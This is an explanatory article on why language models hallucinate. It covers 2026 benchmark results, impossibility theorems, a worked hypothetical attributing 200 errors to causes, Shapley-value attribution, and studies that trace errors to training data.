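By September 2026, models were reaching similar scores in very different ways. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a score of 43 for GPT-6 Astra, which answered more questions correctly, and 42 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which guessed much less. In October, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, with the easiest removed and faulty ones corrected, and its scores are not directly comparable with those from the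 earlier version.

The table combines these results with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and with the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The share of all questions answered wrongly and the values marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Score |
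|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50% | 15% | 8% | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | 65%* | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 69%* | 22% | 46 |

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a much lower rate for Carbon than the 11% Artificial Analysis reports. The 4.2% may be Argon's rate, which rounds to 4%. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places for accuracy in November.

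Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. On version 1, GPT-6 Astra answered 13 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon did, but also about 11 points more incorrectly. Under the confidence-target rule, Astra is better for targets below about 0.53 and Argon is better for higher ones. At a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so Argon would average 0.28 points per question and Astra 0.06.

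Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% between the two versions of the test, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. One possible reason is that faulty questions were corrected, since such questions matter more for a model that makes few real mistakes. But the mix of questions also changed, and the published scores don't show how much each change contributed.

Carbon's results show that a model can be both cautious and knowledgeable. It answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon did, and only about 3 points more incorrectly. But the scores are not direct evidence that rewards for abstaining caused the improvement, because they don't show how Google trained Carbon.

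### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several theorems seem to show that no training method could eliminate hallucination. The best known is from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper treats a language model as a program that always produces an output, and counts any output that differs from the right answer as a hallucination.

The proof lists all possible models and all possible questions in order. It then defines the right answer to the first question to be different from the first model's answer, the right answer to the second question to be different from both of the first two models' answers, and so on. The tenth model is therefore wrong on the tenth question and every question after it. Since every model is somewhere in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

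The proof uses right answers chosen to defeat the models, so it is easy to dismiss as artificial. A 2026 version of the argument instead works with questions fixed in advance, using an idea from mathematical logic called computable inseparability. Two sets of questions are computably inseparable if no program that always answers can say "yes" to everything in one set and "no" to everything in the other.

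Questions about computer programs provide an example. Take all the programs that eventually output either 0 or 1 when given their own code as input, and ask which of the two each program outputs. Every such question has a definite answer, which anyone can find by running the program for long enough. Now suppose a model replies 0 or 1 whenever someone asks about a program. A programmer can write a program, D, that works as follows:

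1. D reads the code it receives as input and asks the model what that code outputs when given itself.
2. If the model replies 0, D outputs 1.
3. If the model replies 1, D outputs 0.

When D receives its own code, it does the opposite of what the model predicted, so the model is wrong about D. Adding meaningless comments to D gives infinitely many new programs with the same behaviour, and the model is wrong about all of them.

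Both arguments depend on the model having to answer. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination because it differs from the right answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can decline to answer, and that doing so isn't a false statement.

The limit remains even if the model may reply "I don't know". Suppose D outputs 0 when the model gives that reply. The question about D still has a definite answer, but the model either gets it wrong or declines to answer. The theorem therefore no longer implies that a model must make false statements, but a model that makes none must decline infinitely many questions that have right answers.

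We can infer little from these theorems about how often a real model must decline to answer, because infinitely many questions can still be a tiny share of what people ask. In 2025, Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues proved that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination negligible, even if infinitely many inputs cause it.

Missing facts impose a similar but more practical limit. If 30% of questions concern people the model has never read about, as in the earlier birthday example, a model that declines those questions can answer only about 70%.

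## How can one model's errors be divided among these causes?

Different causes can produce the same wrong answer. A model that gives a false date of birth may never have seen the true one, may have had no room to store it, or may have failed to recall it. Sometimes the answer key is wrong instead. Testers can separate these cases by changing one thing at a time and counting the errors that disappear. The counts depend on the order of the tests, though, because many errors have more than one cause.

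### Six tests on 200 errors

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 factual questions from memory. According to the answer key, 800 of its answers are right and 200 are wrong.

Testers first need to rule out luck. A model that gets a question right half the time may miss it in one run and answer it correctly in the next, even if nothing has changed. Testers can reduce the effect of luck by collecting eight replies to each question and using the majority answer, as Calderon and colleagues did.

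They start by correcting the answer key, since every later count relies on it. Experts find that 20 of the 200 answers marked wrong were right, which leaves 180 errors. Checking only these failures can overstate the model's accuracy, because some of the 800 answers marked right may match a wrong key. Such checks can change the error count considerably. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean benchmarks, set aside 650 of 5,808 wrong answers, mainly because the output was invalid or the question was defective. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a check of 100 outputs that an automatic grader had scored zero. Only 27% were ordinary mistakes by the model. Another 18% involved cases with too few examples to learn from, and most of the rest came from poor reference labels or the grader.

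Next, the testers put a passage containing the answer into each prompt. The model now gets 150 of the 180 questions right, so it had lacked those facts or failed to recall them. It still gets the other 30 wrong, which points to misreading or faulty reasoning. Such errors are common even in summaries, where the model always has the text. For *HALoGEN* (2025), annotators examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the better models of the time, and 83% misrepresented the text instead of adding outside facts. Supplying a passage can mislead the testers if it states a conclusion that the model would otherwise have had to work out.

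Giving the model web search is a poor substitute for giving it the passage. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), 38.8% of errors were retrieval failures, and another 32.7% occurred when the chatbot used a relevant source whose details differed from those in the original article. According to the paper, these figures do not cleanly separate the search system's errors from the model's, because the model writes the queries and chooses among the sources.

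For the 150 errors that the passage fixed, the testers then remove the answer from the prompt. They ask the model to complete the original text from just before the answer, and separately give it time to think about the question. It gets 60 right in at least one of these ways, which suggests that it had stored those facts but could not recall them directly. It gets the other 90 wrong both ways. Some of the 60 may be guesses. Calderon and colleagues use a separate group for facts that a model gets right only by thinking and cannot complete in their original context.

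The testers then give the same completion and thinking tests to a larger model trained on the same data. It gets 35 of the 90 right, so the data contained those facts and the smaller model probably failed on them because of its size. Neither model answers the other 55 correctly. A larger model may also guess better or learn from fewer repetitions, so the 35 correct answers do not prove that the smaller model had reached its capacity. Counting false statements is an even less reliable test. In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), larger Pythia models produced more made-up facts about fictitious entities than smaller ones, because the smaller ones tended to repeat themselves instead.

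Comparing the base and post-trained versions, as Naboulsi did for citations, shows what post-training adds. If the base version avoids 10 of the 55 errors by giving no definite answer, post-training added those 10. The comparison requires a base model that has not already had similar training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the developers of Olmo 3 included instructions and examples of thinking in the data for its base model, so an earlier checkpoint would make a better baseline.

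Finally, the testers tell the model that a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores zero. The model abstains on 30 of the remaining 45 questions and answers the other 15. As with the prompts of Zong and colleagues, mentioning abstention may explain part of the change, so the testers should keep the wording fixed and vary only the size of the penalty. They should also count how many of the 800 right answers the model now withholds.

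| Cause, with the tests in this order | Errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | 20 |
| Misreading or faulty reasoning | 30 |
| Fact stored but not recalled | 60 |
| Model too small | 35 |
| Unknown fact, answered only after post-training | 10 |
| Unknown fact, answered only without a penalty | 30 |
| Unknown fact, answered despite the penalty | 15 |
| Total | 200 |

### Why the order matters

A false answer about an unknown fact depends on both the model's ignorance and its answering instead of abstaining. Either supplying the fact or getting the model to abstain would remove the error, so the whole error can be attributed to either cause.

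If the testers had stated the penalty right after correcting the key, the model would have abstained on 100 of the 180 questions: 40 of the 55 unknown facts, 25 of the 35 that only the larger model knew, 30 of the 60 it had stored but not recalled, and 5 of the 30 it misread. The passage alone fixes 150 errors and the penalty alone removes 100. These add up to 250, more than the 180 errors in total, because at least 70 errors can be removed by either change.

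Applying one after the other avoids the double counting, but then the first test gets the credit for every error that either could remove:

| Order | Credited to missing or unrecalled facts | Credited to guessing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, then penalty | 150 | 5 | 25 |
| Penalty, then passage | 55 | 100 | 25 |

Both rows describe the same model. Guessing accounts for 3% of the 180 errors in one and 56% in the other.

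Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that have several causes. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, give the example of phenylketonuria, an intellectual disability that develops only in people who have certain genes and eat a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. Almost everyone eats such a diet, so genes explain nearly all the variation in who gets the disease, even though changing the diet prevents it. Similarly, if every model in a comparison always guesses, differences in knowledge will explain nearly all the variation in their error rates, even if a penalty for guessing would remove most of the errors.

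Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, point out that removing a set of causes has the same total effect in any order. In the example, the passage and the penalty together remove 155 errors either way. Ferguson and colleagues also warn that removing one cause can change another, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. A passage may likewise make a model more confident, so testers should rerun the penalty with the passage in place rather than assume its effect is unchanged.

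### Averaging over orders

One way to avoid choosing an order is to try them all and average the results. This average is called the Shapley value, after a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends it for banks that need to explain why two forecasts differ, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies it to changes in a model's performance when the data change. In the example, the Shapley value is (150 + 55)/2 = 102.5 errors for missing or unrecalled facts and (5 + 100)/2 = 52.5 for guessing, which add up to the 155 errors being divided.

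Six tests can be run in 720 different orders. The testers would not need to run each order separately, because the result after any set of tests depends only on which changes are in place. There are 64 combinations of changes, but some would require an extra model, such as a larger base version. When there are too many causes to try every order, Ferguson and colleagues average over a random sample of orders.

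The average also depends on which changes are tested. In the example, either the passage or the penalty would remove the same 95 errors, so each gets credit for half of them. If the testers add another way to make the model abstain on those 95 questions, such as a direct instruction, each of the three changes gets credit for a third. The number of errors attributed to missing or unrecalled facts then falls from 47.5 to 31.7, although the model is the same.

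Nor do Shapley values predict what a repair would achieve. Supplying the passage removes 150 errors, not 102.5. It is more informative to report joint causes as separate groups, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does for diseases:

| What would remove the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| Only the passage | 55 |
| Only the penalty | 5 |
| Either one | 95 |
| Neither | 25 |

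These groups add up to 180 and don't depend on any order.

### Labels and formulas

Reading the wrong answers takes less work than running all these tests. For *Beyond Calibration* (2026), two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers into knowledge gaps, invented knowledge and faulty reasoning. Their agreement score was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. But the "knowledge gap" label could mean that the model hedged, while "invented knowledge" meant that it confidently stated something false. Both can come from the same missing fact, so the annotators' close agreement doesn't show that the labels identify causes.

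Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, propose a formula instead. They represent each reply as a point in a space of meanings and compare it with the right answer and with the model's average reply:

distance from right answer to reply ≤ distance from right answer to average reply + distance from average reply to reply

They call the first term on the right data-driven and the second reasoning-driven. The sum of the two terms is an upper bound on the error, so the terms are not shares of it. For example, if the right answer is at 0, the average reply at 3 and the actual reply at 1, the error is 1, but the terms are 3 and 2. Averaging squared distances over many replies would give an exact split. Even then, if a model made the same reasoning mistake every time, all of its error would fall in the term labelled data-driven.

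Wang and colleagues' coverage–compression bound comes closer to dividing errors by cause, but testers can measure its two terms separately only if they know which facts were in the training data.

### Rules, facts and excess memorization

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* divides the information a model has stored, not the errors it makes. In its theory, rules and atomic facts together determine everything that is true. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, for example, a rule makes Carol Alice's grandmother. The model W trains on S, a random selection of the true statements. Then

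I(W; S) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; B | Θ) + I(W; K | Z)

stored information = rules + atomic facts + excess memorization

Θ stands for the rules, B for the atomic facts, Z for all true statements, and K for the choice of which true statements to include in training. I(X; Y) is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and anything after a bar is already known. Excess memorization is a record of which true statements happened to be in the training data. The equation holds because Θ, B and K together determine S, and the model depends on them only through S.

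The three kinds of information compete for space. Suppose a model can store C bits, spends R on rules and G on excess memorization, and accepts all n atomic facts as true. If true statements are a tiny share of the plausible ones, the share of false atomic statements it also accepts is at least

2^(−(C − R − G)/n)

A model with a million bits for 100,000 atomic facts has 10 bits per fact and must accept at least one in 1,024 false statements. If rules take 300,000 bits and excess memorization takes 200,000, only 5 bits per fact remain, and the minimum rises to one in 32.

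The formula does not identify which false statements the rules pushed out, so it can't fill in a table of causes. Its result also depends on whether rules or facts come first. Suppose there is one rule and one fact, each a random bit, and the model stores only whether the two bits match. That stored bit reveals nothing about the rule alone, so the formula, which puts rules first, counts it as memory for facts. If the formula put facts first, the same bit would count as knowledge of the rule.

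The researchers tested the theory on transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters. Each model trained on all 24,704 atomic facts, plus statements that followed from them by 16, 256 or 6,400 rules. The researchers set a threshold just low enough to accept every true statement, then counted the false atomic statements that also passed. Models of a given size generally accepted more false statements when there were more rules, and larger models accepted fewer.

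This fits the idea that rules compete with facts for space, but the way the threshold is defined could also explain it. The threshold depends on the single true statement with the lowest probability, so a model that fails to apply one rule can do badly on this measure even if it remembers the atomic facts well. The paper calls the evidence qualitative and notes that the experiments did not measure the three kinds of information.

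### When the training data are known

Researchers with access to the training data can check whether it contained a fact, but finding the fact there does not show what caused an error. *HALoGEN* traced software packages that models had invented. For OLMo, whose training data are public, 28 of 73 invented names appeared in the data. For Llama 3 70B, 21 of 29 appeared in C4, a public collection of web text that the researchers used as a stand-in for the model's undisclosed data. Some were names of files in someone's project, and others were real packages that had gone out of use. The text could have prompted these errors, but only training a model without it would show whether it did.

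Controlled experiments make that comparison. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) teaches a model some synthetic facts and withholds others. It then trains the model on questions about both kinds and tests it on a separate set of learned facts. If accuracy on the test facts is lower when the later training includes withheld facts, those withheld facts caused the drop.

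Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, used a similar control to study reinforcement learning. They rewarded six models for correct final answers, even when the reasoning before those answers contained false statements. They then turned these statements into multiple-choice questions and tracked how often the models chose the false option. That rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for false statements from rewarded reasoning, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions left out of training. The models learned the false statements they had retracted while reasoning almost as strongly as those they had not.

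Post-training can therefore change what a model has learned as well as how readily it answers, so the 10 errors in the illustration that appear only after post-training may not all be guesses. However, Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that chooses a false option would not necessarily state it unprompted.

Researchers can also vary how often a model sees a fact. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), each person appears in 40 training sentences. Between 2 and 28 of these contain a particular association, and the rest state neutral facts, so the total amount of text about each person stays the same. However, the experiment adds training to a finished model and does not recreate the unknown data the model first learned from.

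### What outsiders can't test on closed models

Anyone with access to a closed model can correct the answer key, supply a passage, state a penalty and, if the settings allow it, turn thinking on or off. They can also test recall in the original wording if they can guess the source, as Calderon and colleagues did with Wikipedia.

Outsiders usually can't compare models of different sizes trained on the same data, because companies rarely disclose the sizes or the data. They can't compare the base and post-trained versions unless the company provides both. They also can't look up a fact in the training data, retrain the model with a different reward, or examine its internal activity.

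In the illustration, an outsider could still attribute 20 errors to the answer key, 30 to misreading or faulty reasoning, and 60 to failed recall. The outsider could also learn that a penalty makes the model abstain on 65 of the other 90, but not how many of the 90 come from the model's size, missing data or post-training.
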